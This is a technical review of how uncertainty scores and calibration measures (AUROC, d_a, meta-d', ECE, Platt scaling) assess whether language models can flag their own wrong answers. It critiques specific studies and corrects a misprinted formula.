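The test questions should resemble those the system will face, and the model should answer them with the same prompt and temperature it will use in deployment. When counting pairs to compute AUROC, the evaluator should use the exact scores. Sorting the scores into bins first creates a tie between any wrong answer and correct answer in the same bin, even if their exact scores ranked them correctly. With only two bins, flagged and not flagged, the example monitor's AUROC drops from 0.86 to 0.75.

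A test set is only a sample, so AUROC should be reported with a confidence interval, usually computed by bootstrapping. A program randomly draws answers from the test set, with replacement, until it has as many as the test set contains. It computes AUROC on that draw and repeats the process a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. For the example monitor, the interval would be about 0.86 ± 0.03 with 1,000 answers and about 0.86 ± 0.1 with 100 answers, only 20 of them wrong. An evaluator comparing two scores should compute AUROC for both on each draw and look at the difference, because the same hard questions tend to affect both.

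A mixed test set can make a score look more useful than it is. Suppose 500 questions are easy, with 5% wrong answers, and 500 are hard, with 50% wrong. The score is higher on every hard question than on any easy one, but within each half it is random. The overall AUROC is 0.78, yet the operator can't use the score to decide which of the hard answers to distrust. Calculating AUROC separately for each domain, and for each level of difficulty where the evaluator knows it, reveals the problem.

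*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) addresses this concern by adjusting statistically for the strength and quality of the evidence in each case. Models made a forced choice and rated their confidence, and the ratings separated right choices from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.87. Confidence was still higher on correct choices after the adjustment, so easy cases don't explain the whole result. However, conflicting information did not significantly lower confidence.

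### When the two distributions differ in width

When the scores of wrong and correct answers differ in spread, d′ changes with the threshold. A replacement, d_a, allows for this difference.

Let the scores of correct answers have mean μ_C and standard deviation σ_C, and those of wrong answers μ_W and σ_W, both normally distributed. At a threshold t, the false-alarm and hit rates satisfy

z(F) = (μ_C − t) / σ_C and z(H) = (μ_W − t) / σ_W

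Solving the equation for F gives t = μ_C − σ_C·z(F). Substituting that into the equation for H gives

z(H) = (μ_W − μ_C)/σ_W + (σ_C/σ_W)·z(F)

So if an evaluator plots z(H) against z(F) at many thresholds, the points fall on a straight line called the z-ROC. Its slope s is σ_C/σ_W, which equals 1 when the scores of correct and wrong answers are equally spread and exceeds 1 when the scores of correct answers vary more.

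The definition of d_a is the gap between the averages divided by a root-mean-square of the two standard deviations:

d_a = (μ_W − μ_C) / √((σ_W² + σ_C²)/2)

The z-ROC equation says that z(H) − s·z(F) equals (μ_W − μ_C)/σ_W. Dividing the top and bottom of the definition by σ_W therefore gives a form that needs only the rates and the slope:

d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) · [z(H) − s·z(F)]

With s = 1 this is the ordinary d′. The link to AUROC also carries over, so AUROC = Φ(d_a/√2).

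In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli defines s equivalently, as the spread of the noise divided by the spread of the signal, but multiplies the wrong term by it, printing the bracket as s·z(H) − z(F). This would be right only if s were the inverse ratio. To see the difference, suppose the averages are 2 units apart and the standard deviation is 1.5 for correct answers and 1 for wrong ones, so that s = 1.5.

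| Threshold above the average correct answer | F | H | d′ | d_a | Formula as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 2.00 | 1.57 | 2.35 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.84 | 1.67 | 1.57 | 1.70 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 1.33 | 1.57 | 1.05 |

The score is the same in every row, but d_a is the only measure that stays constant. The printed formula varies even more than d′, which it was supposed to correct.

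### Three models, seven temperatures and twenty bins

Cacioli's study is the fullest attempt so far to fit this theory to language models. Three models each answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures from 0.1 to 2.0, for a total of 168,000 trials. Of the questions, 5,000 came from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions, a set of Google searches. Two of the models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, were instruction-tuned, and the third, Llama-3-8B-Base, was not. Cacioli publicly registered the analysis plan in advance.

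The main result was that AUROC rose with temperature while accuracy fell. On TriviaQA, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 increased AUROC from 0.738 to 0.809 for the tuned Llama model, from 0.620 to 0.764 for Mistral, and from 0.751 to 0.857 for the base model. Cacioli attributed the rise to a wider spread of log-probabilities, since the models had not learned anything.

But the two measures of sensitivity conflict. At a temperature of 1, Mistral has the highest d_a of the three models, 1.97, and the lowest AUROC, 0.713. Under normal distributions, a d_a of 1.97 implies an AUROC of 0.92. Cacioli relied on d_a to conclude that Mistral is the more capable discriminator and needs a different criterion rather than further training, but AUROC supports the opposite ranking.

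The binning is the most obvious possible cause. Cacioli sorted the log-probabilities into 20 bins of equal width, with edges set from the answers at a temperature of 1, and joined the resulting points of the ROC curve with straight lines. When a model is very sure of most of its answers, most of their scores fall into a few bins. Straight lines between a few distant points then cut off much of the area under the curve.

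A second paper allows a direct check. Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, reused the same answers, added those of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to reach 224,000 trials, and chose eight bins so that each held an equal share of the answers at a temperature of 1. The current version, dated July 2026, prints AUROC under both the original marking and a corrected one. For TriviaQA at a temperature of 1:

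| Model | Equal-width bins | Implied by the d_a from those bins | Equal-count bins, original marking | Equal-count bins, corrected marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.773 | 0.84 | 0.831 | 0.833 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.713 | 0.92 | 0.855 | 0.792 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 0.836 | 0.85 | 0.839 | 0.847 |

With equal-count bins and the original marking, Mistral's AUROC rises by 0.14 while the base model's barely changes. The equal-width bins had lowered Mistral's AUROC and raised its d_a. The earlier paper recommends Mistral's equal-count d_a, 1.45 to 1.59, which implies an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.87, consistent with the companion's 0.855. These figures seem to conflict with the earlier paper's statement that AUROC was robust to the choice of bins. The misprint in its formula seems not to have affected its calculations, because the companion states d_a correctly and, with the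 original marking, gets nearly the same values for both Llama models.

The slopes need revising as well. When inverted to treat a wrong answer as the signal, the earlier paper's slopes are 1.59 for the tuned Llama model, 1.75 for Mistral and 1.28 for the base model, which would mean that scores vary more for correct answers in all three. But the same paper's maximum-likelihood fit gives the base model a ratio of 0.85, which would mean that they vary more for wrong answers. The companion paper's slope for the base model is also 0.85. Its slopes for the tuned Llama model and Mistral are closer to 1, at 1.10 and 1.28, and Gemma's is 0.99. The spread is therefore unequal in three of the four models, but whether correct or wrong answers vary more depends on the model.

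With fixed bin edges, AUROC would rise with temperature even if the separation never changed. Scores cluster in fewer bins at low temperatures and spread over more bins at higher ones, so the straight lines joining points on the ROC curve cut off less of the area under it. This probably accounts for most of the rise in the tuned models. The tuned Llama model's d_a was 1.43 at the lowest temperature and 1.50 at the highest, with overlapping intervals. In the companion study, the amount of information confidence carried about correctness stayed nearly constant between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0 for all three tuned models.

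The base model's confidence, by contrast, became considerably more informative as temperature rose, under either kind of bin. This is probably because sampling at high temperature makes the model pick improbable tokens, which produces extra errors with conspicuously low probability. These errors are easy to catch, so AUROC improves even though the old errors are as hard to catch as before. An evaluator who tests at a higher temperature than the system will use may therefore overrate the monitor.

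The criteria that Cacioli reports are weak evidence about any actual threshold, because the models answered every question and nobody had set a rule for accepting answers. Mistral's criterion at the lowest temperature also has a confidence interval of zero width, which suggests that it had reached a limit set by the bins.

### Wrong answers as probable as right ones

Cacioli also ran a test that avoids sampling by force-decoding, which means feeding the model a fixed answer and recording the probability it gives each token. The test compared the reference answer, in its most probable accepted wording, with the model's own wrong answer. In most conditions, the model's wrong answers were at least as probable as the correct ones, and d_a was about 0. When Cacioli replaced the model's wrong answers with random wrong answers, d_a rose to between 1.7 and 3.4, equivalent to an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99.

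Some of this follows from how the wrong answers were chosen. A model tends to write text to which it assigns high probability, so its own errors are mostly falsehoods it rates as probable, while the reference answer may use wording the model would never choose. A monitor can still be useful despite a d_a of 0 here, because it compares the model's wrong answers with its own correct ones, and the scores did carry information on that comparison. The result does rule out testing a monitor only on invented wrong answers. The monitor would score very well on them but fail in use, where every error is one that was probable enough for the model to write.

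The models had more knowledge than their free answers showed. Given four options for 2,000 of the trivia questions, the tuned Llama model picked the right one 97.5% of the time, Mistral 94.5% and the base model 80.4%. In the companion's corrected marking, their free answers at a temperature of 1 were right only 58%, 56% and 48% of the time. The wrong options may have been too easy to rule out, which Cacioli acknowledges in calling for harder ones.

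### What marking mistakes do to AUROC

If a marker makes mistakes at random, AUROC moves towards 0.5. Take the example monitor, with 800 correct answers, 200 wrong ones and a true AUROC of 0.86, and suppose the automatic marker misses 30% of the correct answers whatever their score. It then counts 440 answers as wrong, of which 240 are really correct. Those 240 have the same distribution of scores as other correct answers, so comparing them with correct answers gives 0.5. The measured AUROC is

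(200/440) × 0.86 + (240/440) × 0.5 ≈ 0.66

Marking mistakes are seldom random, though. Suppose the marker marks as wrong the 240 correct answers with the highest uncertainty scores. The measured AUROC is then about 0.98, because the high uncertainty on those correct answers is counted as successful error detection. The marker's error rate is the same in both cases, so an evaluator can't tell from that rate alone whether the measured AUROC is too low or too high.

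Cacioli's earlier paper assumed that the 30.1% missed-match rate lowered sensitivity by about the same amount everywhere and so did not affect comparisons between models. The companion study withdraws that assumption. It compared the marker with human judgments for each model and found that the marker had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. The marker failed on answers that contained the accepted name inside a longer sentence, and some models wrote much longer sentences than others.

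A new rule that accepted any answer containing the reference name raised agreement with the human markers from 0.76 to 0.86. Mistral's accuracy rose by 13 percentage points and its AUROC fell from 0.855 to 0.792, while the other three models' AUROCs rose slightly. Mistral therefore fell from first to third in how informative its confidence was. The earlier finding that more accurate models had less informative confidence no longer held. The correlation between the two rankings weakened from −1.00 to −0.80 on TriviaQA and disappeared on Natural Questions. The new marking is still provisional, since in a further human check 18.4% of the answers it had rejected were correct, with rates that differed between models by a factor of 2.4.

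Many hallucination studies mark answers with ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with the reference. The score combines the share of the answer's words that match with the share of the reference's words that match, and studies often count anything below 0.3 as wrong. If the reference is "Paris", the answer "It is Paris" scores 0.50 and counts as correct, but "The capital of France is Paris" scores 0.29 and counts as wrong.

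*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested how much this matters by running six detection scores on answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, across three question sets, and marking every answer with both ROUGE-L and GPT-4o-mini. Three people also judged 200 of Mistral's answers, including many on which the two markers disagreed. They agreed with only 40% of ROUGE-L's "wrong" marks, compared with 74% of GPT-4o-mini's. Both markers caught about 96% of the answers that the people considered wrong, so ROUGE-L's fault was marking correct answers wrong.

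The AUROC of some scores then fell sharply. For Mistral on Natural Questions, perplexity, which ranks answers in the same order as the length-normalised log-probability, went from 0.852 under ROUGE-L to 0.584 under GPT-4o-mini. The paper calculates its headline drop of 45.9% by dividing the loss by the lower figure; as a share of the original, the drop is 31%. Both percentages understate the loss, because guessing already gives an AUROC of 0.5 and perplexity lost about three-quarters of its advantage over that.

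Semantic entropy was steadier, with its average AUROC falling from 0.782 to 0.712 for Mistral and rising from 0.751 to 0.760 for Llama. The choice of marker also changed which score performed best. For Mistral, a score based on the model's internal activations was best under ROUGE-L, at 0.817, but it fell to 0.656 with GPT-4o-mini as marker, behind semantic entropy. Giving the models five example answers reduced the discrepancies, apparently because their answers became closer in form to the references.

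Answer length explains much of this. *The Illusion of Progress* found that scores based only on length rivalled or beat semantic entropy. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) proved that whenever the same factor biases both the score and the marker, the ranking of scores by AUROC shifts systematically. They tested eight scores with seven markers, on four models and four question sets, and found that markers based on a language model were the least biased by length.

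Exact matching avoids the problem when the answer is a number or an option letter, as *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) points out, because the length of the response doesn't affect whether the final answer matches. But a response counts as wrong if the marker can't extract an answer from it, so length still affects the marking if long responses are harder to parse. For free text, the safest check is to have people re-mark a sample of high-scoring answers and a sample of low-scoring ones. If the marker's error rate differs between the two samples, AUROC is inaccurate, and the difference shows in which direction.

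### Meta-d′ and the M-ratio

Psychologists often want to know whether people's confidence uses all the information they had when they made the decision, which AUROC doesn't show. *Measures of Metacognition on Signal-Detection Theoretic Models* (Barrett, Dienes and Seth, 2013) describes the standard set-up. A person classifies a stimulus, for example as present or absent (the type 1 task), and says how confident they are in that classification (the type 2 task).

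Performance on the two tasks is linked. In the standard model, the evidence is a point on a line, the person answers "present" if it lies above a threshold, and confidence grows with the distance from that threshold. Someone with clearer evidence makes fewer errors, and those errors lie nearer the threshold, where confidence is low. For an ideal observer with no bias and two equally common stimuli, the type 2 AUROC works out as

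[Φ(d′/√2) − Φ(d′/2)²] / [2·Φ(d′/2)·(1 − Φ(d′/2))]

An ideal observer with a type 1 d′ of 1.24 has a type 2 AUROC of 0.70, and one with a d′ of 2.84 has a type 2 AUROC of 0.89. The second looks far more self-aware, even though both use their evidence perfectly.

Meta-d′ corrects for this. It is the type 1 d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. The M-ratio is meta-d′ divided by the actual d′. A ratio of 1 means the ratings reflect all the information behind the decision, and a ratio of 0.7 means they reflect only part of it. Maniscalco and Lau set out the method formally in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*.

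*Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) applied it to GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508. In three separate tasks, the models judged whether a sentence expressed positive or negative sentiment, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether it was missing a "the". Each task had 10,000 to 20,000 trials, and the models rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5.

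| Task | GPT-5: d′, M-ratio | DeepSeek: d′, M-ratio | Mistral Medium: d′, M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 3.24, 0.86 | 3.24, 0.69 | 3.27, 0.90 |
| Speech or writing | 2.31, 0.87 | 2.52, 0.65 | 2.30, 0.77 |
| Missing "the" | 2.84, 0.83 | 1.26, 0.71 | 1.24, 0.69 |

In the sentiment row, all three models were almost equally good at the task, but the M-ratio shows that DeepSeek's ratings lost about 30% of the available sensitivity and Mistral's only 10%. Across models and tasks, type 2 AUROC largely followed d′, with a rank correlation of 0.9. M-ratio and AUROC can also disagree. Mistral had a higher M-ratio on speech or writing than DeepSeek had on sentiment, but a lower AUROC, because its task was harder for it.

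AUROC is still the figure that matters for a monitor, since an operator benefits from good separation whatever its cause. The M-ratio helps a developer decide whether to improve the model's judgment or its reports of confidence, but it also has weaknesses. Rahnev (2025) compared the available measures of metacognition and found that none was perfect and most were poorly reproducible when the same people were retested.

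Barrett and colleagues warn against putting type 2 hit and false-alarm rates into the d′ formula. In the standard model, the type 1 threshold splits the evidence in two, so the distributions for right and wrong decisions can't both be bell curves. This reasoning doesn't carry over to the d′ used for monitors when answers are free-form, because no such threshold is involved. Whether those scores follow bell curves has to be measured. Cacioli's z-ROC plots with equal-count bins were nearly straight, with R² between 0.988 and 1.000, as bell curves predict. Where the plot bends, an evaluator can use AUROC instead.

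### When one score plays both parts

Earlier versions of Cacioli's companion study computed M-ratios for free-form answers and reported that they ranked the models in the opposite order to AUROC. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) still cites that reversal as a reason to prefer models with a high M-ratio, but Cacioli has since withdrawn the finding.

A free-form question has no type 1 decision because the model doesn't choose between two stimuli. The only graded signal is the probability of its answer. Cacioli had used correctness as the "stimulus" and the log-probability for both the decision and the confidence rating. Both d′ and meta-d′ then came from a single table of correctness against confidence, so their ratio had to be close to 1.

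Unequal spread moved the ratio away from 1. In the worked case above, the same score gave a d′ of 1.67 at one threshold, 2.00 at a lower one and 1.33 at a higher one. Dividing the second and third values by the first gives 1.20 and 0.80, which would look like differences in self-knowledge even though only the threshold changed. In Cacioli's data, the M-ratios had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the z-ROC slopes.

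The replacement is the mutual information between confidence and correctness, divided by the initial uncertainty about correctness. A value of 0.30 means seeing the confidence removes 30% of that uncertainty. On TriviaQA with the corrected marking, the base Llama model reached 0.300, the tuned one 0.263, Mistral 0.206 and Gemma 0.151, which is the same order as their AUROC ranking. The measure was most useful for comparing domains. Every model had its lowest value in science and technology, where Gemma's was 0.079, compared with 0.275 in popular culture. An operator looking only at Gemma's average would overestimate how many scientific errors the monitor could catch.

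A separate confidence rating solves the problem only if the analysis also uses the answer the model chose. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) had six models answer multiple-choice and arithmetic questions and state their confidence on various scales. On the usual scale of 0 to 100, they report M-ratios from 0.62 for Qwen3-30B to 0.92 for GPT-5.2. But their printed formulas calculate both d′ and meta-d′ from the stated confidence, using different cutoffs, so the ratio compares two points on a single ROC curve. Servajean and Servajean avoided this by calculating d′ from the classifications and meta-d′ from the ratings.

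The same doubt applies to Dai and Wang's main recommendation, a scale of 0 to 20, which raised the M-ratio of every model they tested. Models tend to report particular numbers, and changing the scale can move those numbers from one side of a fixed cutoff to the other without making confidence more informative. AUROC on each scale would be a better test because it uses every cutoff.

The finding about round numbers doesn't depend on the M-ratio. On the scale of 0 to 100, each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68.4% of questions and was right on 79% of those. An operator using its stated confidence could flag the 31.6% of answers rated below 100 or flag every answer, but no threshold would flag a share in between.

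The reported AUROC also looks high given those figures. Gemini's accuracy over all questions was 78%, so its answers at full confidence were hardly more accurate than the rest. In a single pool of answers with these proportions, AUROC could not exceed about 0.57, even if the remaining ratings separated right answers from wrong ones perfectly. Dai and Wang report 0.79, averaged over three question sets. That average is possible only if the sets differed greatly from one another, in which case it describes none of them well.

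### Whether models grow cautious as stakes rise

Signal detection theory can also show whether a model adjusts its decisions to risk. Servajean and Servajean repeated their three tasks with prompts that described one of the two answers as high-risk if wrong. The criterion c here is the point on the evidence line above which the model gives the second answer. A cautious model should therefore lower c when the first answer is risky and raise it when the second is.

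GPT-5 did this in every task. On speech or writing, its criterion was −0.13 with no mention of risk, −1.21 when the first answer was risky and 1.00 when the second was. The other two models' criteria mostly moved in the right direction, but less far. DeepSeek's criterion on sentiment was 0.14 with a warning about the first answer and only 0.31 with a warning about the second, and Mistral's on speech or writing did not respond to a warning about the second answer.

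Small models responded differently to a general instruction to be cautious. When Cacioli gave the tuned Llama and Mistral models a conservative system prompt, they refused 10.6% and 8.0% of questions, their criteria barely changed, and d_a fell by 0.11 to 0.25. GPT-5's sensitivity also changed on the missing-"the" task, where its d′ with a warning about the first answer differed by 41% from its d′ without one. A prompt about stakes can therefore change how well a model does the task as well as how cautiously it answers, so an operator who adds one to a working system needs to measure the monitor again on the new answers.

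## Why good calibration does not guarantee good error detection

When a model is well calibrated, about one in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence will be wrong. A monitor has to identify which answers those are, and even perfectly calibrated confidence scores may be of no use for that.

### Expected calibration error

Few answers have exactly the same confidence, so evaluators who test calibration sort the answers into bins and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

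ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, acc(b) is the share of the bin's answers that are correct, and conf(b) is their average confidence. Suppose one bin has 600 answers with an average confidence of 0.90, of which 80% are correct, and another has 400 answers with an average confidence of 0.60, of which 65% are correct. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. Overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel within a bin but not between bins.

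*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) uses ten bins, a common choice. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) puts the same number of answers in every bin, because a bin with few answers gives an unreliable estimate. Chance raises the ECE even when the model is perfectly calibrated. If a bin holds 100 answers, each with a 90% chance of being right, the share that are right will differ from 90% by about 2.4 percentage points on average.

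ECE also requires the score to be a probability. An evaluator can compute AUROC directly from semantic entropies, such as 0.90 nats, but must convert them into probabilities of error before checking calibration.

### Calibration without sensitivity, and the reverse

Suppose a model gives a confidence of 90% on each of 1,000 answers and gets 900 right. Its ECE is 0, but because every answer has the same confidence, its AUROC is 0.5 and any confidence threshold flags either all the answers or none. The 100 errors can't be picked out this way. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar forecaster as a baseline. Half of the paper's biological hypotheses are true, so a constant forecast of 50% has a calibration error of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5.

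If a calibrated model gives half its answers with 90% confidence and half with 60%, halving every confidence it reports raises the ECE from 0 to 0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.375. AUROC stays the same because it depends only on the order of the scores, which any strictly increasing function of the confidence preserves.

In *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of hallucination detectors, the detector with the lowest ECE on 600 responses was hardly better than chance at detecting errors. This detector, labeled SemE, had an ECE of 0.083 after a correction to its scores and an AUROC of 0.527. Another, SC, had a higher ECE of 0.372 but a better AUROC of 0.638. Calibration can also improve with little change in error detection. When Lamb and colleagues increased the number of sampled answers per question from 5 to 25 for a Llama model, calibration improved, mostly over the first ten samples, while AUROC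 barely changed.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a model's confidence and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong). It penalises miscalibration and rewards a model for giving higher confidence to answers that are more likely to be right. A low ECE is therefore more informative alongside a Brier score or an AUROC.

### Confident errors from a perfectly calibrated model

Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 800 answers with 95% confidence and 200 with 50%. It makes 40 errors in the confident group and 100 in the other. A monitor that flags the 200 uncertain answers catches 100 of the 140 errors and misses the other 40 (29%). No confidence threshold can catch those 40 without also flagging the 760 correct answers that have the same score.

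Calibration limits the error rate among the confident answers, which is 5% here. It doesn't limit the share of all errors that are confident, because that also depends on how many answers fall into each group. The table keeps the model perfectly calibrated and changes only the mix:

| Answers at 95% | Answers at 50% | Total errors | Share of errors at 95% confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
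| 800 | 200 | 140 | 29% | 0.80 |
| 900 | 100 | 95 | 47% | 0.74 |
| 980 | 20 | 59 | 83% | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 50 | 100% | 0.50 |

The model in the lower rows is more accurate, but it makes most of its remaining errors with high confidence, so an uncertainty monitor catches a smaller share of them. Switching to a more accurate model can therefore lower the monitor's AUROC, even though calibration is still perfect and the number of errors has dropped.

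The 5% limit is also only an average. Suppose 700 of the 800 confident answers are about well-known topics and include 10 errors, while the other 100 are about obscure topics and include 30. Overall, 95% of the answers are still right, so the ECE is still 0, but a user who asks about obscure topics gets a wrong answer 30% of the time at a stated confidence of 95%.

### Why next-token training can calibrate meanings

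A language model's initial training rewards it only for giving high probability to the next token of existing text, so any calibration over the meanings of whole answers would have to be a by-product. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) proposes a mechanism that could produce such calibration.

The measure groups sampled answers by meaning, as semantic entropy does, and takes the share of samples in the largest group as the model's semantic confidence. The model counts as right if that group matches the reference answer. If 35 of 50 samples mean "Paris", the confidence is 70%, and a calibrated model is right on 70% of the questions where it has that confidence.

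Suppose instead that it is right on only 60% of them. Its training loss, the average negative log-probability of the reference text, could then be lower. Multiply the probability of every wording in the largest group by 0.6/0.7, and the probability of every other answer by 0.4/0.3. Wordings within a group keep their relative probabilities, so only the part of the loss that depends on the group changes:

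before: −(0.6 ln 0.7 + 0.4 ln 0.3) ≈ 0.696 nats

after: −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4) ≈ 0.673 nats

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no adjustment based on its confidence in the largest group would lower its loss.

To conclude that real models are calibrated, we must also assume that training finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. This assumption is modest, since it doesn't require the model to be the best possible, but existing theory supports only a weaker version of it.

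The adjustment can be hard to learn because the model writes one token at a time. To make a "Paris" answer less likely, it has to change its probabilities from the first token onwards, which requires estimating how likely its answer is to end up meaning "Paris". Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if such estimates are available throughout the answer, a small extra computation is enough to make the adjustment. The estimates concern what the model will answer, so they don't require information about whether that answer is correct.

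The theory therefore predicts that base models, which have had only the initial training, will be calibrated when they answer directly. It does not predict this for models that have had reinforcement learning or similar post-training, which optimises something other than the next-token loss. Calibration should also be less reliable for chain-of-thought answers, in which the model writes out its reasoning first, because on hard problems the model can't predict its final answer until it has reasoned through them.

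### Testing the theory on real models

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used up to 10,000 questions from each of four datasets, two mathematical and two factual, and sampled 50 answers to every question at a temperature of 1.

Nearly all the base models that answered in a word, a phrase or a sentence were well calibrated, including those with under a billion parameters. Their calibration error did not correlate with their accuracy. A model that answers few questions correctly can still be well calibrated if its confidence is usually low, so this result doesn't imply that small models are good at separating their errors from their correct answers.

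Many instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. Comparing three versions of Mistral-7B helps locate the cause. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example answers, which uses the same kind of loss as the initial training, were better calibrated. A third version, also trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, was significantly miscalibrated.

Chain of thought made base models underconfident on mathematics. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the most common answer was almost always right but often had only a weak plurality. If 30 of 50 samples agree, for example, confidence is 60%, but accuracy is near 100% when such answers are nearly always right. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned first were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on the other mathematics set, which consists mainly of competition-level problems.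 Base models were well calibrated on the same kinds of problem when they had to answer immediately, which suggests that the reasoning, rather than the mathematics, caused the miscalibration.

To test the mechanism more directly, the researchers also trained small add-on networks to predict a model's distribution of final answers from the question alone. They did this for five Qwen2.5 base models, each answering GSM8K questions in three styles. Calibration error was low where the add-on closely matched the model's distribution, and high for chain-of-thought answers and for the smallest model answering in full sentences. This agrees with the theory, but it is a correlation across 15 cases from one model family and one question set.

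These results help a monitor less than they might seem to, because even a perfectly calibrated model can produce errors that show no disagreement in a sample of the usual size. Suppose the 800 confident answers in the earlier example each had a semantic confidence of 95%. Ten samples would then all agree about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60), so about 24 of the 40 confident errors would have a discrete semantic entropy of 0.

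The theory also applies only to questions that resemble the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues say it does not cover TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, so miscalibration on those questions would not contradict it.

### Testing against exactly known probabilities

With real questions, an evaluator can see whether an answer was right but not how likely it was to be right, so calibration tests can compare only averages over groups of answers. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by simulating cases in which the exact probability of the outcome can be calculated. Models read short memos and estimate the probability that a paper will be accepted, that a company will default, or that an AI worker has hidden a secret letter in a file name.

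In the file-name task, the worker generates a 16-letter identifier. Half the time it replaces one letter, at a position that depends on the type of report, with the secret letter. The memo shows the identifier and a range of m letters that includes the secret one. If the letter at the relevant position is outside the range, the worker can't have hidden the secret there. If it is inside, the probability that the worker did so is

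(1/m) / (1/m + 1/26) = 26 / (26 + m)

because the worker would produce that particular letter with probability 1/m by encoding and 1/26 by accident. With a range of eight letters this is 76.5%.

The formula also shows how well the best possible monitor could detect errors. In the hardest version, every range has eight letters except the last, which has two. Out of 1,000 memos, an ideal predictor would correctly answer "no" with certainty on about 355. It would answer "yes" on the other 645 and be wrong on the 145 that were accidental matches. Its confidence would be 76.5% on nearly all of the 645 and 93% on the rest. These probabilities would be exact, but most errors would have the same confidence as many correct answers, so the AUROC for detecting its own errors would be about 0.72. No monitor that reads only the same memos can do better, since they contain nothing else that separates an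 accidental match from a deliberate one.

Exact probabilities also allow a stricter test than ECE. Dai and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the extra log loss from using the reported probability instead of the true one. The divergence is zero only if the model reports the true probability for every case. In the peer-review task, 24.1% of papers are accepted, so a forecaster that always predicts 24.1% is calibrated. But it ignores the memo, so its KL divergence equals the mutual information between the memo and the outcome, about 0.36 nats at medium difficulty.

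GPT-5.6 Luna's average KL divergence on this task rose from 0.199 with no examples in the prompt to 0.411 with 50 examples, which was worse than the constant forecast. Jev, a model designed to return probabilities directly, improved from 0.248 to 0.203 with the same examples. Among the 16 models in the main comparison, GPT-5.6 Terra did best on peer review and Claude Sonnet 5.5 did best on the other two tasks.

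The benchmark can also test the calibration measures. Multicalibration requires a model to be calibrated within each of many subgroups, which would expose the obscure-topics problem above. Dai and colleagues estimated multicalibration error for the exact probabilities, whose true error is zero. The estimate was above zero at every sample size they tried. It takes the largest gap across dozens of subgroups and ten confidence bins, and some gap always arises by chance. Evaluators therefore need to know how large an error a perfectly calibrated model would show on a test of the same size. The benchmark's memos come from fixed templates about invented cases, so its model rankings may not carry over to ordinary questions.

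### What recalibration can and cannot repair

An operator who has answers already marked right or wrong can often correct calibration cheaply. Platt scaling fits two numbers, a and b, that convert each confidence p into a new one:

p′ = σ(a · logit(p) + b)

Platt scaling replaces a confidence p with σ(a · logit(p) + b), where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)) and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) is its inverse. Temperature scaling is the special case with b = 0 and a = 1/T. At T = 2, a confidence of 95% becomes 81%, while 50% stays at 50%. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) points out that neither method changes the order of the answers. (For Platt scaling, this requires a to be positive.) A monitor would therefore still flag the same answers in the same order.

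Rescaling can greatly improve calibration. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that it cut one small model's calibration error from 0.189 to 0.037 and another's from 0.286 to 0.053. But the result depends on the method. Platt scaling reduced a Qwen model's calibration error from 0.093 to 0.007, while temperature scaling raised it to 0.144 because the model's stated probabilities took only a few different values.

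Igoe and colleagues tested current models and found both the benefit and the limit. Each model read the results of related experiments and gave the probability that a biological hypothesis was true. Here, AUROC is the chance that a model gives a true hypothesis a higher probability than a false one.

| Model | Calibration error before | After Platt scaling | AUROC before | After Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
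| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.260 | 0.024 | 0.737 | 0.736 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.239 | 0.031 | 0.752 | 0.751 |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 0.270 | 0.028 | 0.704 | 0.703 |

AUROC changed slightly because the researchers fitted separate conversions to different halves of the data. Rescaling improved all three models' Brier scores from worse than a constant forecast of 50% to better than it, so much of their poor performance came from the scale of their probabilities. But the conversion has to be fitted on labelled cases that resemble those the system will face, and Igoe and colleagues warn that it may fail when the cases change.

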